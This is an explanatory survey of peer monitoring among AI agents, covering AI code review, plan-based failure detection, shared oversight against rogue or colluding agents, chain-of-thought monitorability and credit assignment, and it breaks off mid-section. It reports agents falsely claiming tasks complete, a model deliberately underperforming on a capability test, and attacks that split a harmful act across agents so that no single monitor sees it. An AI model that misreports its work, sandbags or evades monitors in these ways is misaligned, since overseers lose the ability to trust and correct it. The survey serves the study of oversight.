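# Peer monitoring in multi-agent systems: how agents observe and assess one another's actions

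## What it means for one agent to monitor another

In peer monitoring, one agent observes the actions of another agent in the same system, judges what those actions achieved, and passes on a judgement that can change what the other agent does or learns. An agent here is anything that takes in information about its surroundings and chooses actions, such as a robot, a program that plays a game, or a language model that edits files and runs commands. Researchers have studied peer monitoring in teams of simulated pilots, in village lending, and in groups of learning programs. It now matters in practice because AI systems check a growing amount of the work that other AI systems produce.

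For example, a coding agent fixes a bug and submits the fix as a pull request, which is a proposal to merge a change into a shared codebase. A second agent reads the change and scores it. If the score is good enough, the change is merged. The first agent's developers may also use the score in training, so that the agent becomes more likely to write the kind of patch that scored well.

Selvanayagam and Ghaleb (2026), in *AI-to-AI Code Reviews of GitHub Pull Requests*, searched public records from January 2024 to April 2026 and counted 248,641 pull requests that an AI product wrote and the same or another AI product reviewed. These made up 8.8% of the agent-written pull requests they could identify. The quarterly count rose from fewer than a hundred in the first quarter of 2025 to roughly 80,000 in the third. Their data included only AI reviews, so some of these pull requests probably had a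 human reviewer as well.

### Observing, assessing and feeding back

The agent that wrote the patch is the actor. The second agent, the assessor, observes the patch, assesses it, and feeds the assessment back into a decision or into training. Each of these three acts can happen without the next, though people tend to group them all under the word "monitoring".

An agent can observe a peer without assessing it. Kaminka and Tambe, in *Robust Agent Teams via Socially-Attentive Monitoring* (2000), give the example of a driver in a convoy who sees the cars ahead swing left and infers that there is an obstacle in the road. The driver learns about the road from the other cars without judging how well anyone is driving.

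An agent can also assess a peer with nothing hanging on the result. Vercel's *58% of PRs in our largest monorepo merge without human review*, an account that the web-hosting company published in 2026, describes a language model that reads every pull request in one large repository and labels it high or low risk. For the first phase of the trial the label appeared as an informational notice and changed nothing about who could merge what, while engineers spent about three weeks adjusting the model's instructions. In the second phase the agent posted its label and its reasons as a comment, which engineers could dispute. Only in the third did a low-risk label approve the change with no human reviewer. The task of the assessor was the same throughout, and Vercel altered only the consequences. (The label estimates how much damage a change could do, which is a different thing from whether the change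 is correct.)

Anthropic's *Code Review* documents a product in which several agents examine a pull request in parallel. The agents post their findings on the relevant lines for the author to see and grade each by severity, but the check always ends with a neutral result and never blocks a merge. A team that wants a serious finding to block a merge has to write its own rule based on the severity counts.

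Agents can also give feedback without assessing the work. Before its trial, Vercel found that human reviewers had approved over half of the pull requests without comment, and 18% in under five minutes. A silent approval may follow a careful reading, but it has the same effect on the code whether or not anyone looked, so feedback alone is poor evidence that an assessment took place.

### Who assesses, and what the feedback changes

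Unlike a supervisor, who has authority over the actor and usually stands outside the work, a peer takes part in the same system and need not have any authority. But a peer often has better information. Varian (1989), in *Monitoring Agents with Other Agents*, studied a principal (the economist's word for whoever hires the agents or lends to them) whose agents can monitor one another's performance. Wernerfelt, in a comment also titled *Monitoring Agents With Other Agents*, identifies the assumption behind one of Varian's results: the agents can tell what type each of them is at lower cost than the principal can. If that assumption is false, much of the reason for using peers as monitors disappears.

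In deployed systems, whether a monitoring agent is a peer or a supervisor depends on how much authority someone has delegated to it. Vercel's classifier can approve a stylesheet change on its own, but on a payments change it can only post a warning and leave the decision to a person. The monitoring agent can also be closely related to the one it monitors. In Selvanayagam and Ghaleb's data, Copilot was itself a reviewer on 95.7% of the Copilot-written pull requests that received an AI review.

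Assessors also differ in where their standard comes from. A teammate has its own task and can judge the actor by how the actor's conduct affected that task. *Inducing Cooperation through Reward Reshaping based on Peer Evaluations* (Hostallero, Kim and colleagues, 2020) describes agents of this kind. After each joint move, every agent calculates from its own rewards how much better or worse it did than it expected, and sends that number to its neighbours. Even when the number is accurate, it covers the effect on only one agent. A monitor, by contrast, is an assessor whose assigned job is to detect faults or misconduct, and it compares the actor's work with a specification or a list of things that should not happen. CodeRabbit, a product that reviews pull requests and writes none, is close to a pure example. Copilot writes some pull requests and reviews others, so it is a monitor only when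 it is reviewing.

The last distinction is whether feedback changes a single decision or the agent's policy, which is its rule for choosing an action from what it observes. A merge label or advice during a task changes one decision and leaves the policy alone. In *Steer, Don't Solve* (2026), a small critic model sends a larger coding agent notes on its errors and strategy while the agent works. On SWE-bench Verified, a standard set of real software problems, the notes raised the resolution rates of six coding agents by 5.6% to 16.0%. The notes give the agent new information to act on, but if the next task begins without them, the agent chooses by the same rule as before.

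One model can also assess another's work during training. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) trained a model to repair code, but most of the practice problems had no environment in which the repaired code could run. For these, another language model graded each repair, and the grade served as the reward. Success on SWE-bench Verified rose from 41.9% to 44.3% in one testing set-up and from 49.8% to 50.8% in another. Where the code could run, the model was trained on test results. *ExecuCritic* (2026) pairs a coding model with a critic that produces a written critique and a score from 0 to 1. It trains the critic on the coder's current output so that the critic learns to recognise the mistakes the coder is making now.

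*How to Interpret Agent Behavior* (Gao, Sun and colleagues, 2026) makes similar distinctions in its catalogue of what agents do. It separates evaluating (judging quality or correctness) from deciding (committing to an option), and reserves "learning" for updates that persist across episodes. Persistence makes an assessor's mistakes more serious, because a habit wrongly rewarded during training can turn up in any patch the agent writes afterwards, whereas wrongly passing a patch lets in only that one.

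### How a learning agent uses a number

Much of the research on peer monitoring uses reinforcement learning, in which an agent improves by trial and error. *A Review of Cooperation in Multi-Agent Learning* (Du, Leibo and colleagues, 2023) describes the standard set-up. At each step the agent observes the state of its environment and acts, and the environment returns a new state and a numerical reward. The agent looks for a policy that earns the largest total reward over time. Later rewards count for less because each is multiplied by a discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, once for every step of delay.

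A value function estimates that discounted total from a given situation, or from a given action in a given situation. The estimate starts out wrong, and the agent corrects it with the temporal-difference error:

error = reward received + γ × value of the next situation − value of the present situation

Suppose a warehouse robot values its current position at 10. It delivers a parcel, earns a reward of 3, and arrives at a position that it also values at 10. With γ at 0.9, the error is 3 + 9 − 10 = 2, so the delivery went better than the robot expected. If another robot had blocked the aisle and the delivery had earned nothing, the error would have been 0 + 9 − 10 = −1. The robot then adds a fraction of the error to its old estimate. With a step size of 0.1, an error of 2 raises the estimate from 10 to 10.2.

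An agent ordinarily doesn't share this number with other agents. Hostallero and colleagues' agents, however, send each other a signal with nearly the same formula, so the robot that lost the delivery would send its −1 to the robot in the aisle.

Multi-agent reinforcement learning puts several learning agents in one environment. Du and colleagues explain that this is difficult because each agent's environment includes all the others, which are also changing. An estimate that was right can become wrong because another agent has learned something. If the whole team shares one reward, the agents also cannot tell from that single number which of them earned it. If each has its own reward, they may have reason to work against each other.

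A language-model agent fits the same description. The model reads instructions, files and the output of earlier commands, then writes the next command. Ordinary software runs the command and returns the result as more text. The model's trained parameters determine the agent's policy, which is how it responds to that text. Developers can change the policy by training the model further, while an assessor that only writes comments changes the text the model reads.

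### Two learners and the prisoner's dilemma

A social dilemma is a situation in which each agent gains by acting selfishly but all do better if all cooperate. The prisoner's dilemma is the smallest example. Two agents each choose to cooperate or defect, and neither knows the other's choice in advance. Hostallero and colleagues use these payoffs, with the first agent's reward listed first:

| | Second agent cooperates | Second agent defects |
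|---|---|---|
| **First agent cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **First agent defects** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

An agent earns 4 by defecting and 3 by cooperating if its partner cooperates, and 1 by defecting and 0 by cooperating if its partner defects. In *Dynamic Incentivized Cooperation under Changing Rewards*, Altmann, Phan and colleagues (2026) call the temptation to defect against a cooperating partner greed, and the temptation to defect against a defecting partner fear. They note that the exact figures do not matter as long as exploiting the other agent earns more than mutual cooperation, which must earn more than mutual defection, which must earn more than being exploited.

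Suppose two independent learners play the game repeatedly. An independent learner uses only its own observations and rewards and treats the other agent as part of the environment. If the partner cooperates with probability p, cooperating earns 3p on average and defecting earns 4p + (1 − p) = 3p + 1, so defecting earns exactly 1 more whatever the value of p. Early on, when both agents choose at random, each finds that cooperating earns about 1.5 and defecting about 2.5, so each defects more often. That lowers p for the other, and both estimates fall, towards 0 for cooperating and 1 for defecting. The gap between them never closes, so neither learner has a reason to return to cooperating. They end up with 1 each, when mutual cooperation would have given them 3 each. When Hostallero and colleagues ran independent learners on this game, the learners settled on defection.

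An agent that switches to defection against a cooperating partner gains 1 and reduces the partner's reward by 3, but the reward it learns from doesn't include that loss. Its partner's reward does reflect the loss, so peer monitoring can supply the missing information. Once Hostallero and colleagues added the partner's evaluations to each agent's reward, cooperation became the better choice for both.

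The argument above assumes that learners keep no record of their partner's last action. Other solutions exist if they do. *A brief review of evolutionary game dynamics in the reinforcement learning paradigm* (2026) describes memory-two bilateral reciprocity, a strategy that researchers discovered using multi-agent reinforcement learning and that, as its name suggests, responds to earlier rounds. Reciprocity still requires an agent to observe its partner, even if it never sends the partner an assessment.

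### Where the idea comes from

Builders of robot and software teams took up the problem in the 1990s because their agents kept failing without noticing. Kaminka and Tambe worked with simulated helicopter pilots and soccer players. In one run, two attack helicopters were supposed to land at a way-point while a scout flew ahead, but a sensor failed on one of the attackers and it flew on beside the scout. In another, an attacker missed the radio call to join the fight and stayed behind indefinitely. Kaminka and Tambe collected dozens of such reports. The agents involved never detected the error, though human observers usually saw it quickly. Each agent had taken the others' silence to mean that all was well. To fix this, Kaminka and Tambe had agents infer from a teammate's visible behaviour which plan it was following, and compare that with the plan the team was meant to share.

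Economists had come to peer monitoring by studying credit. In a 1990 paper on peer monitoring and credit markets, Stiglitz used the Grameen Bank of Bangladesh as his example, as Varian had. The bank lent to groups of about five farmers who were jointly responsible for repayment, and the other members could get no further credit until the group had repaid its existing loans. The bank's default rate was about 2%, compared with 60% to 70% at some other lenders. This difference shows why the scheme drew attention, but it cannot be attributed to monitoring alone, because the farmers also chose their own groups.

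Researchers in multi-agent learning later let agents reward and penalise one another directly. Altmann and colleagues trace several versions, in which agents give away reward as an extra action, learn which incentives to offer, or exchange tokens of a fixed size. In their own method, agents exchange the differences between their rewards.

Current interest in using language models to check other models comes more from the volume of their output than from this theory. Gao and colleagues observe that coding agents now run for hours or even days and leave free-form text records that people struggle to interpret at scale. *Who Finishes the Job?* (2026) cites a study in which 61.4% of agent-written pull requests had no record of human review. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) surveys research in which automated agents do a substantial part of the reviewing, and the people involved are often steering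 the agent rather than examining its code themselves.

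## Deciding who watches whom and what they can see

The designer of a peer monitoring system has to decide early who watches whom. One central monitor can watch every agent, or each agent can watch its neighbours. The designer can also divide control over a decision among several agents, so that more than one can stop a bad result. The assessor also needs evidence, and it matters a great deal whether that evidence is what the actor says, what it does, what results from its actions, or how it made its choice.

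### One central monitor or many local ones

Central monitoring takes little computation because only one agent has to read the log. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists clear accountability and easy debugging among the advantages of putting a single manager in charge of a system. Many systems already have such a manager, an orchestrator that splits up the task, assigns the pieces and tracks progress. *InconLens* (2026) points out that the orchestrator's messages are a compact summary of the whole run.

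A central monitor can also detect patterns that local monitors miss. *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* (2026) describes a hypothetical system of 45 agents that pass cases to one another. The operators expect single agents to resolve 85% of cases and three-agent chains to make up 2%, but single agents resolve only 67%, and 18% of cases are passed around in loops. Each handover may look sensible to the two agents involved, so the problem shows up only when someone counts handovers across the whole system. *The Troy Moment* (2026) cites research on attacks that exploit the same weakness. Different agents propose, execute and justify a harmful act, so a monitor assigned to any one of them may see little wrong.

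On the other hand, if a central monitor gets confused, the whole system loses its check. Its context window, which is the amount of text a model can take in at once, also has to hold everything that every agent did. Local monitors avoid both problems, but several agents then have to do the watching. (The number of peers an agent hears from also affects how well it learns, which is a separate question.)

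### Inferring a teammate's plan from its behaviour

Kaminka and Tambe used their simulated helicopter pilots, a scout and two attackers, to work out what central and distributed monitoring can each detect. The pilots had to rely on watching one another because constant radio reports were impractical in hostile territory and because in some failures the radio itself had broken.

The method uses a library of plans arranged as a tree, with the mission at the top, team plans below it, and individual actions, such as flying low or sitting on the ground, at the bottom. All three pilots should follow the same team plan together, such as flying the planned route or waiting at the way-point. A monitoring pilot takes a copy of the tree for each teammate and marks every path that fits what it can see. An attacker that has landed may be waiting at the way-point or may have obeyed an order to halt. A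 scout flying forward may be looking for the enemy or may have missed the way-point. The monitor then compares the pilots' team plans from the top down, and any difference counts as a failure.

Since several paths usually fit, the monitor needs a rule for choosing among them. Kaminka and Tambe define the coherence of a guess as the number of agents divided by the number of different plans it assigns them. For the three pilots, a guess scores 3 if it puts them all on one plan and 1 if it puts each on a different plan. A monitor that picks the most coherent guess assumes that the team agrees unless its behaviour rules that out.

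Kaminka and Tambe prove that this rule makes detection sound, meaning that every failure the monitor reports is real. If all the pilots are on the same plan, then "everyone is on this plan" is one of the available guesses and no guess scores higher, so the monitor picks a guess with full agreement and raises no alarm. But detection is not complete, meaning that the monitor can miss failures. Kaminka and Tambe checked all eight combinations of pilots seeing or missing the way-point. Six of these produce a disagreement, and an attacker using the rule caught four. In the other two, the scout was on a different plan from both attackers, but it flies forward on either plan, so the monitoring attacker assumed that it agreed.

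When the attacker picked the least coherent guess instead, it reported a failure in all eight cases, including the two in which the pilots agreed. Kaminka and Tambe prove that no fixed rule based on coherence alone can be both sound and complete. If a teammate behaves identically on plan 1 and plan 2, a monitor on plan 1 sees the same thing whether or not the teammate agrees with it. The monitor must therefore give the same answer in both cases, and in one of them that answer is wrong. A monitor can do somewhat better by keeping both the most and the least coherent guess and checking with its teammates only when the two disagree. This cut the number of cases that needed checking from eight to four.

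Detection improves when every pilot monitors. The scout easily catches the two failures that the attacker missed, because the attackers fly under one plan and land under the other, so their behaviour cannot match the scout's own plan. Kaminka and Tambe call an agent a key agent for a pair of plans if its visible behaviour differs between them. If every pair of team plans has a key agent, and all members watch the key agents using the most coherent guess, detection is both sound (every alarm is real) and complete (at least one member notices every failure). If some pair lacks a key agent, detection is again either sound or complete, but not both.

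An agent can detect a failure even when its guesses are wrong. In one case, the scout concluded that both attackers had received an order to halt, when they were actually waiting for a signal that had been lost. Neither halting nor waiting matched the scout's own plan, so it still detected the failure despite getting the cause wrong.

The proof assumes that the monitor's guesses always include the true plan. This is plausible for pilots with a fixed library of plans, but much less so for a language model that can write any command. The pilots also weren't trying to disguise what they were doing. And the method only detects disagreement, so it couldn't detect the error when all three pilots missed the way-point and flew on. AI monitors that make the same mistakes as each other have a similar weakness.

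### The same comparison with language models

*POIROT* (Dellibarda Varela, Sendra-Arranz and colleagues, 2026) compares central and distributed ways of identifying which component caused a failure in a finished session run by a team of language-model agents. In the version that worked best, each agent reviews the session from its own log, writes a report on itself and its peers, and votes privately on who was at fault. In the central alternative, a single model of the same kind reads the whole log at once.

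The private votes were more accurate than the single evaluator in all nine combinations of three models and three sets of sessions, and significantly so in eight. One set contained 121 failures from general-purpose agent teams, and the other two came from a team for children's robot-assisted walking therapy and a twelve-agent trading system. The biggest gap was in the trading sessions, where one model identified the fault 83.3% of the time by voting and 33.3% as a lone evaluator.

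The single evaluator often wrongly blamed the same trading agent, the Fundamentals Analyst. Each of the three models judged 85 trials in which another component was at fault. As lone evaluators, they blamed the analyst in 42, 68 and 36 of those trials. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues suspect that the log was too long for the evaluator to handle, and that a conspicuous but harmless oddity in the analyst's data led it to blame the analyst.

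The advantage of voting depended on the agents judging independently. When they read each other's reports before voting, accuracy in the trading sessions fell by 49 percentage points with two of the three models. Most reports mentioned the odd data, so agents that had already identified the real culprit added the analyst to their votes, and the analyst often received the most support. Letting the agents question one another recovered only part of the loss and used roughly 80 to 110 times as many tokens (the units of text that models process) as the single evaluator. Independent voting used 5 to 23 times as many, so it makes more sense for investigating known failures, which is what Dellibarda Varela and colleagues tested, than for watching every routine task.

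### Sharing the power to prevent harm

An agent that notices a problem also needs a way to stop it. In *Peer Oversight in Collective Decision Making*, Mohsen and Naumov (2026) ask how a designer can divide control so that several agents could have prevented any harm that occurs.

They represent a collective decision as a map of positions joined by arrows. At each position one agent chooses which arrow to follow, and some of the final positions are harmful. An agent is responsible for a harmful outcome if, at some position along the way, it had a strategy that would have kept the group out of every harmful outcome whatever the others did. A procedure has peer k-oversight if every harmful outcome has at least k responsible agents.

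Sometimes nobody is responsible for a harm. In one example, three factories take turns dumping a load of pollutant, each into one of the two lakes it borders, and two loads in the same lake kill its fish. If the first factory uses Lake A and the second uses Lake C, the third kills fish whichever lake it uses, because it borders only A and C. The second factory could have used Lake B, but the third could still have killed fish by dumping into Lake A, so the second could not guarantee safety by itself.

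The main example has six factories and three lakes. Each lake borders four factories, and the fish die only if all four dump into it. An AI agent called Red decides for factories 1 and 4, Amber decides for 2 and 5, and Green decides for 3 and 6. After the first three loads there are two possibilities:

- Each lake has one load. Only two of the remaining factories border any given lake, so no lake can end up with more than three loads and the fish are safe.
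- One lake has two loads, and it is the only lake in danger. The fish die only if both of the remaining factories on its shore dump there. Those factories belong to different agents, and either agent could save the fish by using another lake. If the fish die, both agents are responsible.

This is two-oversight, and it protects against a single rogue agent. If Red deliberately pollutes the endangered lake, the other agent with a factory there can still save the fish, since its strategy works whatever Red does. The argument extends to collusion because, under (k+1)-oversight, every harmful outcome has at least k+1 responsible agents. If k agents collude, at least one agent outside the group could have stopped them.

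Mohsen and Naumov prove that if any division of control gives k-oversight, then some division among exactly k agents does too. With the six factories, one agent can take the first three and another the last three. Whatever the other agent does, each can limit every lake to three loads by putting one load in each.

The general construction gives every position a number, which is roughly how many separate wrong turns lie between that position and unavoidable harm. Agent 1 controls the positions numbered 1, agent 2 controls those numbered 2, and so on up to k. A move can lower the number by at most one, and the agent in charge always has some move that doesn't lower it. If the group starts at k or higher, it can reach harm only after each of the k agents has made an avoidable move that lowers the number. A computer can calculate these numbers in polynomial time, so the work grows manageably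 with the size of the map. The numbers can also be used to tell when k-oversight is impossible, as with the three factories in the first example, where no division of control gives two-oversight.

All of this depends on the definition of responsibility. Under another common definition, the responsible agent is the one that removed the last chance of a good outcome. Only one agent can do that when agents move in turn, so two-oversight would be impossible.

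An agent may also be able to prevent harm without seeing it coming. In Mohsen and Naumov's model, a strategy specifies a move for each exact position, so the model assumes that the agent knows which position it is in. Red doesn't need this knowledge in the lake example, because if it always sends its two loads to different lakes, no lake it borders can receive all four. Code reviewers may need it. Suppose two reviewers can each veto a merge. A sabotaged patch and a sound patch lead to different positions, so each reviewer has a strategy that rejects the first and accepts the second, and both are responsible if the sabotage gets through. But if the patches look the same to the reviewers, the only safe strategy they can follow is to reject everything. The monitoring attacker had the same difficulty with a scout that flew forward on either plan. So k-oversight counts the agents that could have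 intervened, some of which may have had no reason to.

A reviewer with the power to overrule another agent can also turn right decisions into wrong ones, as *Who May Overrule the Agent?* (2026) found in tests of language-model reviewers. Giving the reviewer an explicit list of actions to choose from eliminated this problem for one of two models, but that model then also declined to make useful corrections.

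### What the assessor can see

The UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) uses "monitorability" to mean how well people can tell from the available evidence what an AI system is doing and whether it is working as intended. The easiest evidence to get is usually what the monitored agent says.

Messages are valuable to cooperating agents. Kaminka and Tambe measured how long groups of simulated soccer players took to agree on a new plan. The goalkeeping group in their 1997 team took 32.8 ticks of the game clock on average without messages and 5.8 with them. The 1998 players, who were better at sensing the field, took 13.3 ticks without messages and 3.7 with them. Watching the surroundings made up for only part of the missing communication.

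However, an agent's messages can be false. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) cites deployed agents that reported tasks as complete when the system's state showed otherwise. Agents' accounts of themselves can also be uninformative without being lies. In *Do LLM Agents Compromise Like Humans?* (2026), what agents said about responsibility for a joint decision had little connection with how much they had compromised.

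Actions are harder to misrepresent, and a monitor can often check them before they take effect. *ORBIT* (2026) includes a monitor that reads one message or tool call at a time, with no memory of earlier ones. It rates how suspicious each one is from 0 to 1, and by default the system blocks anything scoring 0.5 or more. This is simple and fast, but a monitor with no memory will struggle to recognise harm that builds up over several innocent-looking steps.

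Sometimes an agent's action is harmless but its reason for acting is the problem. *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (2026) gives the example of a model that deliberately does badly on a test of dangerous capabilities. The wrong answers hurt nobody, but the people running the test need to know why the model gave them.

A monitor can read the reasoning that many models write out before they act, known as a chain of thought. According to AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), one frontier agent typically reviews both the actions and the reasoning text of another. *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (2026) compared these kinds of evidence in small models that run text through the same layers several times. Monitors that saw only actions did much worse overall than monitors that saw the reasoning, although actions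 were sometimes enough. On a legal-judgment task, the action-only score for the larger model was above 95%. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026) cites a finding by Guan and colleagues that longer chains of thought are generally easier to monitor.

*Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) notes that readable reasoning helps only if the monitor is capable enough to use it, does not collude with the model, and is not fooled by a rationalisation. The evidence that reasoning provides may also be getting worse. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, tested frontier models before release and found that many of the properties monitoring relies on are weakening, some faster than they had expected.

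A monitor with enough access can examine a model's internal state, the numbers inside the network as it computes. *Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?* (2026) describes studies in which researchers learned more from these numbers than from the written text. In one, they could detect that a hint had changed a model's answer even when the reasoning never mentioned the hint. A teammate built by another company would rarely have this access, so internal evidence is mainly available to monitors run by the actor's own developer.

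Outcomes such as a failed test or dead fish in a lake can establish whether something went wrong, but only after the damage is done, and they often don't show which agent caused it.

### Paying for each inspection

Inspecting every step is expensive, so a designer also has to choose where to look. *The Critical Horizon* (2026) analyses this for processes with many steps, where the aim is to tell two versions of a process apart from their results. If each run gets m inspections along the way, then

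total cost = number of runs × (cost of the final check + m × cost of one inspection)

Each inspection adds a fixed amount of work to a run, but it can greatly reduce the number of runs needed, because evidence of an early difference fades with every later step. Suppose there are twelve steps and half the signal survives each one. With only a final check, the number of runs needed is proportional to 2¹², or 4,096. Two evenly spaced inspections shorten the longest gap between checks to four steps, which reduces that figure to 2⁴, or 16. If an inspection takes as much work as the final check, each run now takes three times as much work, but the minimum total falls from 4,096 units to 48. Five inspections reduce it to 24, and adding more doesn't reduce it further.

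The placement of inspections matters as well as their number. In *AgentSoV*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) borrow a method engineers use to place sensors along a production line. They divide an agent team's run into stages and summarize each stage's output in a few numbers. From fault-free runs, they estimate how variation passes from one stage to the next, and therefore how a fault at each stage would affect later outputs. They then choose to inspect the stages whose outputs best distinguish the possible faults, within a fixed budget.

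For example, the same wrong final answer can result if a search agent retrieves a wrong fact or if the coding agent after it makes a mistake. Checking the search result distinguishes the two cases, whereas a second check further downstream may add almost no information. Zhang and colleagues also found that influence fades with distance, much as in the cost formula. In one system, the average influence of an input on a failing stage was about 0.40 when the input came one stage earlier and 0.13 when it came four stages earlier.

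How many stages needed watching depended on the system. In Magentic-One, where an orchestrator directs several workers, watching 10% of the stages worked as well as watching all of them. In a chain of tool calls, watching more stages improved accuracy. In a third system, hiding the output of either of two particular agents improved the diagnosis, so more evidence can make it worse. Even full observation worked poorly, though. With every stage in view, the method found the exact failing step in 39.3% of the Magentic-One failures, compared with 31.5% for GPT-5.5 when it read the whole log at once.

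Zhang and colleagues diagnosed finished runs, so their savings apply to investigating failures afterward. Stopping a failure in progress is harder. In *AgentForesight* (2026), an auditor sees a run only up to the current step and must either name the first decisive error so far or declare the run safe. Waiting another step would give the auditor more evidence, but it would also let the actor take that step.

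## Measuring what another agent's action achieved

An assessor that can see what a peer did still has to work out what difference the action made, which is hard when several agents act at once. Suppose three robots each choose a target to search, and the team scores one point for every different target it covers. Two robots go to target A and the third goes to target B, so the team scores 2. If every robot receives that 2 as its reward, the reward does not show that the two robots at A duplicated each other's work.

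Measuring what one agent's action achieved is known as the credit assignment problem, and it gets harder as a team grows. If one robot in a team of a hundred can change the team's score by at most a point, while the other 99 may move it by several points in either direction, the robot can hardly detect its own effect. Wolpert and Tumer, in *Optimal Payoff Functions for Members of Collectives* (2001), compare this to paying staff in stock options, which works better in a small company because employees of a large one struggle to see how their work affects the share price.

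Wolpert and Tumer look for a reward that is aligned with the team's score, so that an agent can't raise its own reward by lowering that score. The reward should also depend mainly on the agent's own action, so that the agent can learn from it. A shared reward is perfectly aligned, but in a large team it depends mostly on what everyone else does.

### The difference reward

The difference reward compares the team's actual score with the score it would have had if one agent had done something else:

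difference reward = team score − team score with this agent's action replaced by a default

The default action for the search robots is to stay at home. If either robot at A had stayed at home, the team would still have scored 2, so each of them earns 2 − 2 = 0. If the robot at B had stayed at home, the team would have scored 1, so that robot earns 2 − 1 = 1.

Suppose there is a third target that nobody is searching. If one of the robots at A moves there, the team's score rises from 2 to 3 and the robot's own credit rises from 0 to 1. Whatever default the designer picks, the two always change by the same amount, because the subtracted term doesn't depend on what the robot does. Wolpert and Tumer call one version the Wonderful Life Utility, after the Frank Capra film in which a man sees what his town would have been like without him.

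The subtraction also removes much of the noise. If a robot on the far side of the map finds another target, both terms go up by one and the difference stays the same. Each robot's credit depends only on whether anyone else is at its target, so a teammate at the same target could compute it without the team's total. A shared reward can require far more information. *Collective Intelligence, Data Routing and Braess' Paradox* (2011) gives the example of a large computer network, where each router would need the throughput of the entire network at every step.

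Wolpert, Tumer and Bandari tested the idea on a packing problem in *Improving Search Algorithms by Using Intelligent Coordinates*. Each of 20 agents chose a bin for one item, and the aim was to use as few bins as possible. After 200 steps, agents learning from the difference reward used 3.3 bins on average, and 72% of their runs came within one bin of the best result. Otherwise identical agents that shared the team's reward used 7.8 bins on average, and none of their runs came that close. In *Collective Intelligence for Control of Distributed Dynamical Systems*, however, where agents choose which night to visit a bar, both rewards eventually led to the best possible outcome, but the difference reward did so far sooner.

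The measure can mislead when used to appraise past work. The two robots at A each earn 0, but the team would lose a point if both stayed home. A manager who dismissed every robot with zero credit would leave target A unsearched. One remedy is the Shapley value, a rule from game theory that averages an agent's contribution over every order in which the team could have assembled. Whichever robot reaches A first adds a point and the other adds nothing, so each gets half a point on average. The robot at B gets 1, and the credits now add up to the team's score of 2. But calculating the Shapley value exactly requires a score for every possible subset of the team, of which there are 8 for three agents and 1,024 for ten.

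The opposite problem arises in tasks that *Counterfactual Conditional Likelihood Rewards for Multiagent Exploration* (2026) calls tightly coupled, which give no reward unless a minimum number of agents act together. Suppose two robots must lift a box together to earn one point. If both lift, removing either one loses the point, so each gets full credit for it. If only one turns up, both get a credit of 0, so the difference reward does not distinguish the robot that did what it should have from the one that did not.

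The choice of default matters too. In another of Wolpert and colleagues' experiments, 100 simulated people each picked three music formats out of four. Agents did worse when the default was to pick no formats than when it was to pick all four. This fits Wolpert and Tumer's advice to choose a default close to what the agent does on average. They also considered using the average itself, with a reward called the Aristocrat Utility that subtracts the team's expected score over all the actions the agent might have taken. This is circular, because giving an agent a new reward changes its average behaviour, and the reward is then no longer the right one.

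### COMA's counterfactual baseline

A difference reward needs some way to find out what the team would have scored. In a simulator, one can replay the moment with a different action. Foerster, Farquhar and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Multi-Agent Policy Gradients*, wanted to train teams of soldiers in the video game StarCraft, which cannot easily be reset and replayed in this way. Their method, COMA, uses a learned estimate instead. During training, a neural network called a critic sees the state of the whole game and estimates the total future reward that will follow from the agents' joint action. Its estimate is written Q. The credit for one agent's action, its advantage, is then

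advantage = Q(actual joint action) − average of Q over the agent's possible actions

The baseline averages the critic's values for the agent's possible actions, weighting each by the probability that the agent's policy gives it and holding everyone else's actions fixed. Suppose a soldier can attack or retreat, and the critic values these at 6 and 2 given what the soldier's teammates are doing. The soldier attacks with probability 0.25 and retreats with probability 0.75. The baseline is 0.25 × 6 + 0.75 × 2 = 3, so attacking has an advantage of 6 − 3 = 3 and retreating has an advantage of 2 − 3 = −1. Training therefore makes the soldier more likely to attack.

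Foerster and colleagues make the same comparison as the Aristocrat Utility but avoid the circularity. Their baseline is the same whichever action the soldier takes, so it makes the training signal less noisy without changing, on average, the direction in which training pushes the policy.

Calculating the advantage takes little computation once the critic exists. Five agents with ten actions each have 100,000 possible joint actions, and a network with one output per joint action would be impractical. COMA's critic instead takes the other agents' actions as input and produces ten numbers, one for each action of the agent being assessed.

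Foerster and colleagues compared COMA with independent learners and with a version that had the same kind of central critic but used an ordinary baseline, the estimated value of the whole situation. The table gives the average percentage of battles won.

| Battle | Independent learners (better of two versions) | Central critic, ordinary baseline | COMA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 marines | 56 | 83 | 87 |
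| 5 marines | 63 | 71 | 81 |
| 5 wraiths | 57 | 76 | 82 |
| 2 dragoons and 3 zealots | 27 | 39 | 47 |

The difference between the last two columns is the effect of the counterfactual baseline, which added 4 to 10 points. The 4-point gain is within the margin of error. In three of the four battles, giving the critic a view of the whole game contributed more of the improvement over independent learning than the baseline did. In the hardest battle, a simple hand-written rule won 63% of the time, well ahead of COMA's average.

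An action's advantage depends on how the agent usually acts, so it is a poor measure of how useful the action is. Suppose the soldier learns to attack 90% of the time. The baseline rises to 5.6 and the advantage of attacking falls to 0.4, although attacking is exactly as useful as before. The small advantage is fine for training, since the soldier has little left to learn, but an assessor who reported 0.4 as the value of the attack would badly understate it.

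The other weakness is the critic, which may be wrong about actions that the agents have rarely tried. In *Difference Rewards Policy Gradients*, Castellini, Devlin and Oliehoek (2020) avoid estimating Q. When the reward function is known, they calculate the difference directly from it. When it isn't known, they train a network to predict the reward. The network can also be wrong, but it doesn't have to predict everything that follows from an action.

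### Counterfactual credit in teams of language models

A soldier in StarCraft has a short list of possible actions, but a language model's action is often an entire message, and no one can list all the messages it might have written. To get around this, researchers have recently tried deleting the agent's message or sampling a few replacements for it.

Li, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-Agent Collaboration*, use deletion. Their team has a Thinker, which writes out some reasoning about a maths problem, and a Solver, which reads the reasoning and gives the final answer. To find the Thinker's credit, they have the Solver answer the problem again without any help:

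Thinker's credit = score of the team − score of the Solver alone

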